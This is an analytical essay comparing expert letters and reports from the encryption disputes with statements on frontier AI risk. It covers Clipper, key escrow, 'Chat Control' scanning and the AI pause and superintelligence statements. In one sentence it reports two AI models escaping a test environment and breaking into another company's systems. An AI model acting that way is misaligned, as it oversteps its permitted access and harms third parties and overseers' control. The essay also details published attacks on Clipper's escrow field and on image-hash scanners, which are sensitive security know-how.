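# Expert statements in the crypto wars and on AI risk: a comparison

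## The two disputes and the statements they produced

A collective expert statement is a letter, report or short declaration that specialists sign together to influence a public decision. Two fields have produced many of them. Cryptographers, who design and attack methods for keeping information secret, have signed them since the early 1990s to oppose government plans to read encrypted data. AI researchers, joined by staff and heads of AI companies, have signed them since 2023 about the dangers of more capable AI. The cryptographers have mostly wanted governments not to do something they had planned, while the AI signatories want governments or companies to do something new. A few people have taken part in both disputes, including Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of modern cryptography, who signed a letter against a government encryption plan in 1994 and a statement on human extinction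 from AI in 2023.

### Encryption and government access

Encryption scrambles a readable message with a key, a long secret number, so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. An eavesdropper without the key has to guess it, and modern keys are far too long to guess. Until the 1970s, encryption was used mostly by armies and diplomats. Then in 1976 Hellman and Whitfield Diffie published a method by which two strangers can agree on a secret key over a line that others are tapping, which made strong encryption available to ordinary companies and people. Police and intelligence agencies, which had relied on wiretaps, looked for ways to keep them working. The disputes that followed, over government limits on encryption and government access to encrypted data, are called the crypto wars.

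An email company that encrypts its customers' mail but keeps the keys can still read the mail, and a court can order the company to hand it over. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient have the keys, so the company carrying the messages cannot read them or give a court readable copies. Exceptional access is any technical arrangement that lets authorities read encrypted data without the user's cooperation.

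The oldest of these arrangements is key escrow, also called key recovery, in which a third party holds a copy of the key. On 16 April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a version built around a device called the Clipper chip. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described the plan a month later (EFF 1993). The chip would encrypt voice calls, and two escrow agents would each keep half of each chip's key so that neither could eavesdrop alone. Officers with a court's permission would obtain both halves and combine them to listen. The administration kept the chip's encryption algorithm classified, so outside cryptographers could not check it for weaknesses.

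Diffie told a House subcommittee in May 1993 that the Clipper proposal was premature at best. In January 1994 the campaign group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR, 1994) coordinated a letter to President Clinton opposing it. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and security experts published a report on such schemes in general, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. When law enforcement agencies renewed their demands two decades after Clipper, *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) examined the question again for the internet of that time.

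Client-side scanning works without access to the encryption keys. Software on the user's phone checks a picture or message before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it, and reports a match to the company or the police. To find pictures the police already know, the software computes a fingerprint of each image, a short code that should still match after the image is resized or compressed, and compares it with a list of known fingerprints. Detecting new pictures, or adults' attempts to groom children in chats, requires a program that judges unfamiliar content. Fourteen security experts examined the method in a 2021 report, *Bugs in Our Pockets*.

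Client-side scanning became a legislative issue in May 2022, when the European Commission introduced the CSA Regulation. This proposed EU law on online child sexual abuse, which critics call "Chat Control", would let authorities order services to detect such material. Scientists have written to the EU about it five times, most recently in *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). One of their arguments against client-side scanning is that end-to-end encryption means only the sender and recipient have access to a message, so inspecting the message on either person's phone breaks end-to-end encryption, however well the encryption works in transit.

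### Frontier AI, extinction risk and the pause

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Developers train a model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers based on enormous quantities of data. Few firms can afford to do this at the largest scale, so a request to slow frontier development concerns few companies.

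Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. One worry is misalignment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a gap between a system's goals or behaviour and its developers' intentions, which may stay hidden until the system gains more autonomy or capability. Another worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors and each generation builds the next one faster than people could. The two worries compound each other, since a misaligned system designing its successor could pass on its faults before anyone noticed.

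A pause is a halt to training more capable models, either for a set time or until developers meet certain conditions. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on sale.

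Two later requests were similar to a pause but differed from it. The institute's statement of October 2025 concerned superintelligence, defined by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Its signatories want a prohibition with no set end date, to last until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and strong public support for doing so. In July 2026, company staff used the word "pace" in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to mean deliberate, coordinated slowing. The signatories asked for the means to do this later, but did not ask any company to slow down now.

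### The main statements

Most signature lists stay open after publication, so the number of signatures depends on when they were counted. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 names on the pause letter when it became public on 29 March 2023, a week after its official date; the Future of Life Institute later showed 31,810. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch of the superintelligence statement to 22 October 2025. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, described it in its newsletter, and later reached 134,015. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list for the July 2026 staff statement on its first day and found 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August, the software developer Simon Willison gave the figure as 1,324.

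The scientists' letters on the CSA Regulation grew in the same way, on a smaller scale. *Hundreds of scientists warn against EU's proposed CSA Regulation* (2023), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported over 300 signatories for the first letter. Scientists wrote further letters in May and September 2024. TU Darmstadt's *Chat Control* (2025) reported more than 450 signatories for the September 2025 letter at its launch, and Cyprus Mail's *Scientists and civil society call for consultation on digital rights* (2025) reported more than 780 by mid-October. The December 2026 letter went from 594 names on 1 December to over 650 a day later, according to *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros* (2026), by the Spanish blogger Alvy.

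| Date | Statement | Signatories at or near publication | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1994 | Letter to President Clinton | 41: 18 cryptographers and security experts, 8 from privacy and civil liberties groups, 15 from industry and academia | Withdraw the Clipper proposal |
| May 1997 | *The Risks of Key Recovery* | 11 cryptographers and security experts | No single demand; a warning about the risks and costs of key recovery |
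| July 2015 | *Keys Under Doormats* | 15 computer scientists and security experts | Caution over any mandate for exceptional access |
| October 2021 | *Bugs in Our Pockets* | 14 computer scientists and security experts | No single demand; a warning against client-side scanning |
| July 2023 | First scientists' letter on the CSA Regulation | Over 300 scientists | Do not proceed with the law as proposed |
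| September 2025 | Fourth scientists' letter | Over 450 scientists from 34 countries | Drop the scanning rules in the Council Presidency's July draft |
| December 2026 | Fifth scientists' letter | 594 scientists from 34 countries | Reject indiscriminate scanning; scan only suspects whom a judicial authority has identified |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Over 1,100 researchers, entrepreneurs and others | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months |
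| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction risk | Over 350 AI scientists, company heads and public figures | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Over 50,000, among them scientists, religious leaders, politicians and artists | Prohibit development until two conditions hold |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,134 employees of AI companies | US support for an international effort to build the tools for pacing |

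### Four kinds of statement

A petition combines a request with as many suitable names as its organisers can collect. The 1994 letter, the scientists' letters on the CSA Regulation and the pause letter are all petitions, though their organisers differed widely on who was suitable. Only people with a doctorate or equivalent may sign the December 2026 letter, so its 594 signatures measure professional opinion. Anyone could add a name to the pause letter, and the Future of Life Institute then checked email addresses, filtered out spam and duplicates, and had staff review the entries. The pause letter's 31,810 signatures therefore measure public support.

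The reports of 1997, 2015 and 2021 are technical reports, in which a few authors argue at length. A reader with the right training can test the argument regardless of who wrote it. An engineer may give more weight to a good analysis with eleven signatures than to a letter with thousands. Most officials, however, cannot test the argument and rely on the authors' reputations instead.

The one-sentence declaration of May 2023 is at the other extreme and contains no argument. The organisers wrote in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many shared it. A belief is common knowledge when people know that the others hold it too, and know that the others know this. A researcher who fears looking foolish can speak once hundreds of respected colleagues have publicly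 done so. But because the statement is so brief, people can sign it for different reasons and with incompatible policies in mind.

Statements by insiders carry weight because of the signatories' jobs. Employees of frontier companies see systems before the public does, and calling for restraints on their own industry might cost them money, so the usual suspicion that experts exaggerate to promote their work is harder to apply to them. But their employers may also influence the statements. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording of the July 2026 statement. Officials reading it therefore have to decide how far it reflects the views of staff and how far it reflects the position of the firms.

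Some texts mix these kinds. The superintelligence statement is as short as a declaration but open for signature like a petition, and the letters on the CSA Regulation contain a fair amount of condensed technical argument.

### Experts and uncertain officials

In a 1992 article, *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, the political scientist Peter Haas offered an explanation of why experts sometimes sway governments. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Disagreement on any of these weakens the group.

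Experts gain this influence when officials face a new technical problem and may not know what each option would lead to, or even which option serves their own interests. The officials turn to people who seem to know. Those people then define the problem, rule out some options, and may take posts inside the agencies that decide. Haas studied the scientists who helped bring about the international ban on chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer, as an example of this.

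The cryptographers fit the definition well. All eleven people who wrote the 1997 report were among the fifteen who wrote the 2015 one, and the field agrees that a design should be tested by publishing it and letting others try to break it. Haas's condition of uncertainty is harder to find. In 1994 the National Security Agency, which employs cryptographers, was already moving to deploy Clipper in civilian agencies, so the White House had technical advice. Outside experts had more to offer legislators and companies without such staff.

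Uncertainty is clear in the case of AI, since the developers themselves disagree about what their systems will soon do. The signatories of the May 2023 statement shared a concern but no stated policy. Supporters of the October 2025 statement share a demand, but they include Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, whose support does not rest on professional knowledge of machine learning. Under Haas's theory, these supporters would be a political coalition that contains an epistemic community.

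### Grading policy effects

A policy effect is a traceable change in official conduct, and it has four grades. The lowest is *cited*, when an official quotes the statement or answers it in a speech, a hearing or a government paper. The second is *text changed*, when drafters add, alter or strike wording in the direction the signatories wanted. The third is *decision taken*, when a government or legislature adopts or drops a measure in line with the request. The highest is *decision that lasted*, when the decision still stands after the next draft, election or crisis. A statement can reach a higher grade without the lower ones, since a government can drop a plan without mentioning its critics. Durability is a separate grade because proposals return. The European Parliament took a position favouring targeted detection in November 2023, but three years later scientists were again writing to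 the EU about indiscriminate scanning.

Experts tend to write when a decision is near, so a decision will often follow soon after a statement even if the statement had no effect on it. CPSR released its letter as an internal review of encryption policy neared its end. The scientists' letter of December 2026 appeared a week before the Council Presidency was due to discuss the proposal on 8 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026).

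Experts also rarely object alone. According to CPSR, several hundred respondents had already opposed Clipper in the Commerce Department's consultation, and fewer than a handful had supported it. In 2023 EDRi listed more than 133 organisations and companies with similar concerns about the CSA Regulation, as well as the EU's data protection authority and the lawyers who advise EU governments. Good evidence that the scientists caused a particular change would be an official document that relies on their argument, or an altered clause that addresses a point only they had raised.

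When experts ask a government to drop a plan, they can appear to have succeeded even if it fails because of cost, poor sales or a change of minister. A request for new institutions is less likely to be met by accident, but the same events may prompt both the request and the government's action. The staff statement of July 2026 came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan also reports that the Trump administration had already spent two months restricting the release of advanced models. Altman had been discussing the need to slow down with White House officials. Any later American move towards pacing could result partly from the break-in, the administration's existing policy or those private conversations, even though it came after the statement.

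## The technical case against key escrow, 1994 to 2015

Nobody outside government could settle most of the early objections to the Clipper chip. Whether officials deserved to hold people's keys was a political question, and only people with security clearance could examine the chip's encryption algorithm. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that as a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories he looked for a question that an experiment could answer. He chose to ask what stopped someone from using the chip's encryption without sending the data that let the police listen in.

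### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. According to Blaze, the government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative with built-in police access, and AT&T agreed to use that instead. In return the government promised to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

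The Clipper chip encrypted speech with Skipjack, a cipher designed by the NSA. Skipjack keys were 80 bits long, against 56 bits for the standard civilian cipher of the time, so an eavesdropper trying to guess one would face about 17 million times as many possibilities. But *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued that February, names the cipher without describing it. The NSA allowed Skipjack only inside tamper-resistant hardware. A small panel of civilian experts had reviewed the algorithm, but in its notice approving the standard, NIST (1994) recorded complaints from 164 individuals and three industry organisations that they had too little information to comment fully.

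At the start of each call, the two devices agreed on an 80-bit session key for that call. Each chip also had its own permanent unit key, which the manufacturer had programmed into it. Before sending any speech, the chip assembled a 128-bit package called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. The package contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), a copy of the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits), a number computed from other data so that the receiving device could detect damage or tampering. The chip then encrypted the whole package with a family key that all compatible chips shared.

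Police who intercepted a call would decrypt the LEAF with the family key to get the chip's serial number. They would send that number and their legal authorisation to the two escrow agents, both federal agencies, and receive the two halves of the chip's unit key. Each half was 80 bits long, the same length as the key. The key had a 1 wherever the halves differed and a 0 wherever they matched, so a thief with only one half would learn nothing about it. The police could then rebuild the unit key, use it to decrypt the session key, and use that to decrypt the call.

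Key escrow would not work if users could leave out the LEAF, so the receiving chip was designed to decrypt only after it had received a LEAF that was valid for the current session key.

### Blaze's counterfeit LEAF

After Blaze and his colleague Steven Bellovin posted a factual summary of an NSA briefing online, the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters, gave him sample cards with which he could test this safeguard, and agreed that he could publish his results. The card was a plug-in laptop module for encrypting email and files. It contained a close relative of the Clipper chip, and a programmer could send it data and read its responses directly.

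In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) first tried loading a LEAF from an earlier session key, then versions of a genuine LEAF with single bits altered. The card rejected them all, so the checksum evidently covered both the session key and the entire LEAF.

The receiving chip had only the session key and the family key. Without the sender's unit key, which only the two escrow agents together could supply, it could not decrypt the copy of the session key inside the LEAF to check it. It could verify only the 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values.

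Someone who wants to evade a wiretap therefore does not need a genuine LEAF. The evader generates 128 random bits and uses their own card to test whether the string passes as a LEAF for the current session. When the card decrypts the string with the family key, the bits in the checksum position are effectively random, so they match the required value once in 65,536 tries on average. The evader repeats this until a string passes, then sends it in place of the LEAF. The other person's unmodified chip accepts it, and the two communicate with the full strength of Skipjack. Police who decrypt the fake find a meaningless serial number, so they cannot tell the escrow agents which key they need.

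Each try took 38 milliseconds, so 65,536 tries would take 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes. An earlier draft had put the time at 28 minutes, which Bellovin (1994), in *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack*, explained as 2^15 tries at 50 milliseconds each. The average is 65,536 tries because the family key conceals the checksum, which makes each try a fresh draw with a one in 65,536 chance of success. It would be half that if someone could work through the checksums in order without repeats.

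Blaze also considered how the government might fix the design. The first two search times in the table are his, and the others come from the same multiplication.

| Set-up | Average number of tries | Time per try | Average search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card | 65,536 | 38 milliseconds | 42 minutes |
| 60 cards working in parallel | 65,536 | 38 milliseconds | Under 45 seconds |
| One card, with the check slowed down | 65,536 | 2 seconds | 36 hours |
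| One card, with a 32-bit checksum | 4.3 billion | 38 milliseconds | 5 years |
| One card, with a 64-bit checksum | 18 billion billion | 38 milliseconds | 22 billion years |

Slowing the check would delay honest callers, and an evader with 60 cards could still finish in 36 minutes. A longer checksum would stop the search, but the 128-bit package had no spare bits. Engineers would have to enlarge the package and rework the existing chips and protocols, or leave out part of the encrypted session key and have the police guess the missing bits. Blaze understood that the NSA meant to discourage the attack in later devices, so the designers could fix this particular flaw.

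Two people who both wanted to evade the police were harder to stop. Each could have their own chip generate a LEAF and feed it back to the same chip, so that neither sent a LEAF to the other. In one common encryption mode, this garbled only the first block of the message, and the sender could put a dummy block there.

The New York Times put a leaked draft of Blaze's paper on its front page, and on 2 June 1994 NIST published its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. NIST did not dispute the measurements. It pointed out, as Blaze had, that the attack did not expose users' conversations and was too slow for live telephone calls, which Blaze called perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. It added that anyone determined to avoid a wiretap would do something easier, such as buying a device without escrow or encrypting the call a second time. This was a reasonable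 defence of the chip's engineering, but it was awkward for the policy because critics had asked from the start why criminals would choose a system that the government could decrypt.

Blaze's finding changed the kind of evidence available to critics, though it had little effect on the secrecy of telephone calls. Officials could weigh the January 1994 letter to President Clinton only by its arguments and signatories, whereas anyone with a card and a computer could repeat Blaze's test. He also noted that only the first attacker needed expertise, because a programmer could turn the method into a software patch and distribute it over the Internet for people with no special skill to install.

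### The 1997 report on key recovery

By 1997 the US government was promoting "key recovery", in which private firms might hold the keys and the technical details varied from product to product. A flaw in Clipper was little evidence against these newer schemes. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, therefore analysed what governments required of every design. Police wanted access without the user's knowledge, both to calls and messages in transit and to stored files, and they wanted it from encryption products everywhere. Under US Commerce Department rules, a company holding keys would have to produce one within two hours, at any time of day.

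The authors concluded from these requirements that any key recovery system must have two features. The first is a way to get the readable message outside the normal decryption process. The second is a highly sensitive secret, or a collection of them, that must be kept both safe and readily available for a long time. Splitting the keys between several agents, or storing them all in one fortified building, would remove neither feature.

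Supporters of key recovery said that businesses needed it anyway, for employees who lose their passwords. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997) argued that businesses need something different. A company may want a spare key to its stored files, but nobody needs a spare key to a phone call, because if the key fails the phones can agree on a new one. A company also recovers keys locally, through people who know each other, and has no reason to hide this from the employee. Police access has to be secret, so the key's owner, the person most likely to notice misuse, cannot watch for it.

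"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) sorted the harm into risk, complexity and cost. Insiders at a recovery agent could sell keys or hand them over under blackmail, and outsiders who broke in would find many customers' keys in one place. Splitting keys reduces this danger, but it at least doubles the agents' costs, and the police still end up with a whole key that someone could steal. Key recovery also destroys forward secrecy, which prevents someone who steals today's key from reading yesterday's conversations. A phone can provide forward secrecy by deleting each call's key when the call ends, but a system that must be able to decrypt the call months later has to keep the key or another secret that can decrypt the call.

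To show how complex the system would be, the authors worked out what one request would involve. The recovery agent would have to confirm that the requester was a real police officer, that the court order was genuine, and that it covered this user and this period. It would then have to find the key, deliver it securely and record what it had done, all within the two hours. More than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone might make such requests, so staff could not rely on knowing the officers personally, and criminals can forge identity documents. Electronic identification also depends on keys, so a thief who obtained one officer's signature key could use it to request many other keys.

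The costs of a key recovery system would include round-the-clock staff, government inspection of products and agents, and longer software development times. The report suggested that the total might reach many billions of dollars, but it gave no detailed estimate because nobody had published an economic model of such a system. Cost is therefore the least developed part of the report, though one of its points doesn't depend on figures. A recovery agent would have to keep the ability to decrypt its customers' data even if it went bankrupt or a customer's competitor bought it.

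The evidence that these dangers were real came largely from failed designs. Researchers had found weaknesses in most of the proposed systems, including the NSA's. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* attributed these weaknesses to the difficulty of the task rather than to incompetence, since it considered the NSA perhaps the most advanced cryptographic organisation in the world. The preface to its second edition (1998) described the paper's main finding as "substantively unchallenged" after a year.

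### Keys Under Doormats

By 2015 the critics had no specific design to attack. James Comey, the FBI director, had asked for a "front door" into encrypted data, and David Cameron, the British prime minister, had said there should be no means of communication that the authorities could not read. Neither had said how this would work, so Abelson and colleagues made up two plausible cases, a worldwide messaging app and a locked smartphone, and tried to add police access to each.

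Many systems already protect a message by encrypting it with a one-time session key, then encrypting that key with the recipient's public key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data, but only the recipient can decrypt that data. Under the usual escrow proposal for a messaging app, the sender's app would also encrypt the session key with an escrow agent's public key and attach this extra copy to the message.

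In a simple escrow scheme, the key to each message is also encrypted to the escrow agent's public key, so anyone who stole the agent's private key could unlock every message sent this way. Companies were adopting forward secrecy, which limits the damage from a break-in to messages sent between the theft and its discovery. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) states that all known methods of third-party escrow are incompatible with forward secrecy. Escrow also weakens authenticated encryption, in which one key both hides a message and proves that nobody has altered it, because an agent who holds that key can forge messages as well as read them.

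Key escrow for smartphones is difficult at scale, although it seems easier because the police have the device and many companies already keep spare keys to their employees' laptops. A manufacturer holding a master key would have to check requests from thousands of police forces around the world. If each country required its own key on phones sold there, the police would still be unable to open a foreign visitor's phone, and that visitor might be a terrorism suspect. If border officials installed a key on arrival, officials in other countries could install spyware on American travellers' phones.

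"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) also warned that an access feature would introduce bugs. Hundreds of thousands of software developers would have to build and test it, and outsiders would find it hard to test because the police would use it secretly. Heartbleed was a recent example of how long such mistakes can last. One missing check in software that about two-thirds of websites used for encryption went unnoticed for two years and left 17 percent of websites open to data theft. Other flaws dated from the American export restrictions of the 1990s, which had forced companies to include deliberately weak encryption. Some websites still supported it two decades later to avoid losing visitors with old software.

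Stored keys had also become more attractive to thieves. Intruders had recently stolen personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, on which many federal agencies relied. Engineers normally protect such valuable secrets by keeping them offline or dividing them among several people, as Clipper's designers had done, but "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) argued that police demands for rapid access would make this impractical.

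*Keys Under Doormats* ended with 25 numbered points, most of them questions, that governments should address before drafting a law. The questions included whether the rules would cover machines that exchange data with other machines, such as medical sensors and power grids, whether outside experts could inspect the technical details, who would be liable if a bug exposed everyone's messages, and what would happen to the law if it brought little benefit. The list moved the burden of proof onto officials. Bellovin, a co-author, explained in Bellovin (2015), *Keys under the Doormat*, that without a published plan, officials could dismiss any criticism by saying they had something else in mind.

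### How much the argument proves

Escrow adds risk almost as a matter of logic, because a system with a second way in can fail in every way the original could and in at least one more. The size of the added risk is a question of fact that depends on the design and on the people running the system. Whether the risk is worth taking also depends on how many crimes the police would solve with the access, which the reports contain little attempt to measure.

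Neither the 1997 report nor the 2015 report proves that an acceptable design is impossible. Abelson and colleagues conceded in 1997 that it might be possible to run a particular escrow system in a relatively secure way, often at tremendous cost to users. They said that a global system was beyond the "current competency" of their field, and they declined to endorse or condemn any specific proposal. The 2015 finding on forward secrecy covers only "known" methods, so a new method could overturn it. Some experts defended escrow, and not all of its critics considered it hopeless. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, attacked Clipper and several rival designs and then suggested how to build better ones.

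Most earlier designs had flaws, which is a reason to expect the next one to fail too. Flaws can also take a long time to appear. Abelson and colleagues gave the example of a well-known protocol published in 1978, in which a researcher found a security hole 17 years later. A supporter of escrow could fairly complain that no new design can quickly be shown to be free of such flaws, but cryptographers apply the same standard to ordinary encryption and usually wait years before they trust a new protocol.

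Another criticism of the 25 points is that only some of them are technical questions, whose answers cryptographers are well placed to judge. Others concern how much economic harm is too much, or whether companies may refuse to comply on human rights grounds. Governments settle questions like these whenever they write laws, and skill in mathematics gives cryptographers no special authority over them.

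Opponents of escrow had some evidence that police could manage without it. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40 percent of wiretaps might be intelligible, but this did not happen. Blaze found that the official count for 2010 listed 3,194 wiretaps. Police encountered encryption in six of them, and it did not keep them from the evidence in any of those cases. These figures are strong evidence against the predictions of the 1990s. They are weaker evidence about 2015, because popular messaging apps had begun to use end-to-end encryption by then.

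### Wiretap systems in the wrong hands

The best evidence on the size of the risk comes from telephone networks, where governments have long required or encouraged built-in wiretap functions. The case cryptographers cite most often happened in Greece. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed it in *The Athens Affair* from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed hidden software in the computers that connected calls for Vodafone Greece. The software used the computers' own wiretap functions to copy calls on about 100 phones and send the copies to other handsets. The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy.

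Vodafone had not bought the wiretap system, but a software upgrade in 2003 had installed the part that copies calls, without the part in which staff enter warrants. In a complete system, an audit can find unauthorized taps by comparing the phones being tapped with the list of warrants. Vodafone had no such list, and the intruders kept their own list of numbers in a hidden area of memory. Engineers found the software only because it interfered with text messages, and they removed it in March 2005. By then the tapping had lasted about seven months, though Abelson and colleagues say ten. Prevelakis and Spinellis did not know who was responsible. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million.

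Spinellis reports in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Blaze and Bellovin both cited the affair as evidence that wiretap interfaces attract abuse, and that Bellovin also stressed the importance of logs and procedures. An official who favours police access could accept Bellovin's point about logs and procedures and reply that a complete, well-run system would have exposed the intruders sooner. But the company had not asked for the wiretap function and was in no position to guard it, which supports the cryptographers' worry about the thousands of small developers who would have to install one.

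A case in Italy bears more directly on the danger from insiders. According to Abelson and colleagues, people inside Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, journalists and politicians, apparently for money. Better technology would not necessarily have helped, because the people running the system were abusing it. Abelson and colleagues also report that the NSA found security problems in every telephone switch it tested that had built-in wiretap access. This would be the broadest evidence, since it does not rely on selected scandals, but it comes from a private conversation with a former NSA official, so outsiders cannot check it.

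A larger intrusion came to light in the United States in November 2024, when the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. Chinese agents had earlier broken into a similar database of surveillance targets at Google. Such records are valuable to a foreign intelligence service because they may show which of its own people are under suspicion.

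Official statements establish that the Salt Typhoon hackers reached data connected with wiretaps, but not that they broke in through the wiretap functions, as commentators often claim. Fortune (2024) reported in December that officials believed the hackers wanted broad access to Americans' communications, beyond the court-order data, and that investigators did not yet know the full number of victims.

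The intruders in Greece and the United States did not steal escrowed keys, because telephone companies can already listen to the calls they carry. These cases are therefore analogies to key escrow. However, they come from a small number of regulated companies with similar equipment and their own security staff, while the 2015 proposals would have extended access requirements to millions of apps whose developers often have neither.

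## The technical case against client-side scanning, 2021 to 2026

Client-side scanning does not touch encryption keys, so many of the arguments against key escrow did not apply to it. Supporters could say that nobody held a spare key and that messages were still end-to-end encrypted in transit. Critics had to explain what was wrong with software that reads messages on the phone itself. Apple gave them a concrete design to examine in August 2021, when it announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a list of known child abuse images. Apple delayed the plan within weeks and later dropped it.

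### How a scanner recognises an image

An ordinary hash function turns a file into a short code, and changing one pixel produces a completely different code. Anyone could evade a scanner built on such codes by re-saving the picture in a slightly different form. A perceptual hash function computes the code from what the picture looks like, so near-identical pictures get identical or similar codes. Apple's function, NeuralHash, required identical codes for a match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool of its kind, accepts codes that are numerically close.

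The list of codes comes from organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, which are legally protected in keeping abuse images that most people may not possess. A company builds the list into its software and sends it to every phone through routine updates. If a picture matches, a second automated check would probably follow on the company's server, and an employee might then look at the picture before anyone told the police. Companies have long run the same process on their own servers. Moving it to the phone lets the people it is meant to catch take the software apart and test it.

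A list cannot detect pictures that nobody has classified yet. To find these, a company trains a classifier, a machine-learning program, on abuse images and harmless ones until it can score an unfamiliar picture. Grooming detectors score conversations in a similar way. The company chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent people.

### Evasion, repurposing, abuse and attack

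Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, argued that scanning on the device would catch few determined criminals while putting everyone else at risk. A criminal can escape a scanner inside one app by switching to another. A scanner in the operating system would be harder to avoid, but it could access everything on the phone, like the spyware that police install on a suspect's phone with a warrant. Criminals can also alter their pictures to avoid detection. In an experiment, Jain and colleagues hid 99.9 percent of images from the scanner with nearly imperceptible changes. Looser matching would catch the altered copies, but it would flag too many pictures for people to review.

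Governments could also repurpose the scanner. Because it only compares codes, it would flag a photograph of the Tiananmen protests if that photograph's code were on its list. Users cannot check the list, because the images it is meant to cover are illegal to possess. A scanner on a company's server can examine only what people upload, but a small change could let a scanner on the phone examine private notes and photographs that the owner never meant to share.

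People close to the victim could also abuse scanning. Some scanners look for nudity and alert a parent or another family member, so an alert could reveal a gay teenager's private pictures to their parents or help a violent partner monitor their victim. Harassers already send abuse images to journalists and then report the journalists to the police, and automatic reporting would make this easier on a large scale.

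The scanner would also give hackers something new to attack. Abelson and colleagues pointed to Green Dam, a program that China ordered onto all new personal computers from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. A bug let any website the user visited take control of the computer. Attackers could also exploit the scanner's updates. French and Dutch police took over EncroChat, a chat app popular with drug dealers, by sending a doctored version through the app's own update server. A criminal or foreign agency that controlled a scanner's updates could reach far more phones.

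The arguments about evasion and bugs rest on experiments and long experience with similar software. The argument about repurposing is partly a prediction about politics, and Green Dam, which an authoritarian government imposed, is weak evidence of what a democracy would do. Abelson and colleagues had better evidence in the EU's own plans, which by 2020 covered terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. They argued, against the claim that law would keep scanning narrow, that only policy, and nothing in the technology, prevented its expansion.

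### The NeuralHash collisions

When two different pictures have the same fingerprint, cryptographers call it a collision. Some collisions happen by chance. Researchers found two pairs of unrelated photographs with matching NeuralHash codes in ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images widely used in AI research. To trigger a false alarm on purpose, someone would need to construct a picture that matches a particular existing one, which is harder.

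Apple's scanning system never launched, but a version of NeuralHash was already present in the iPhone's operating system, and outsiders extracted it in barely two weeks. According to Abelson and colleagues, within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had built several deliberate collisions (different images with the same hash) and released a toolkit for making more. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) later reported forcing collisions for about 90 percent of the images tested. Most of the altered images had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hardly noticeable.

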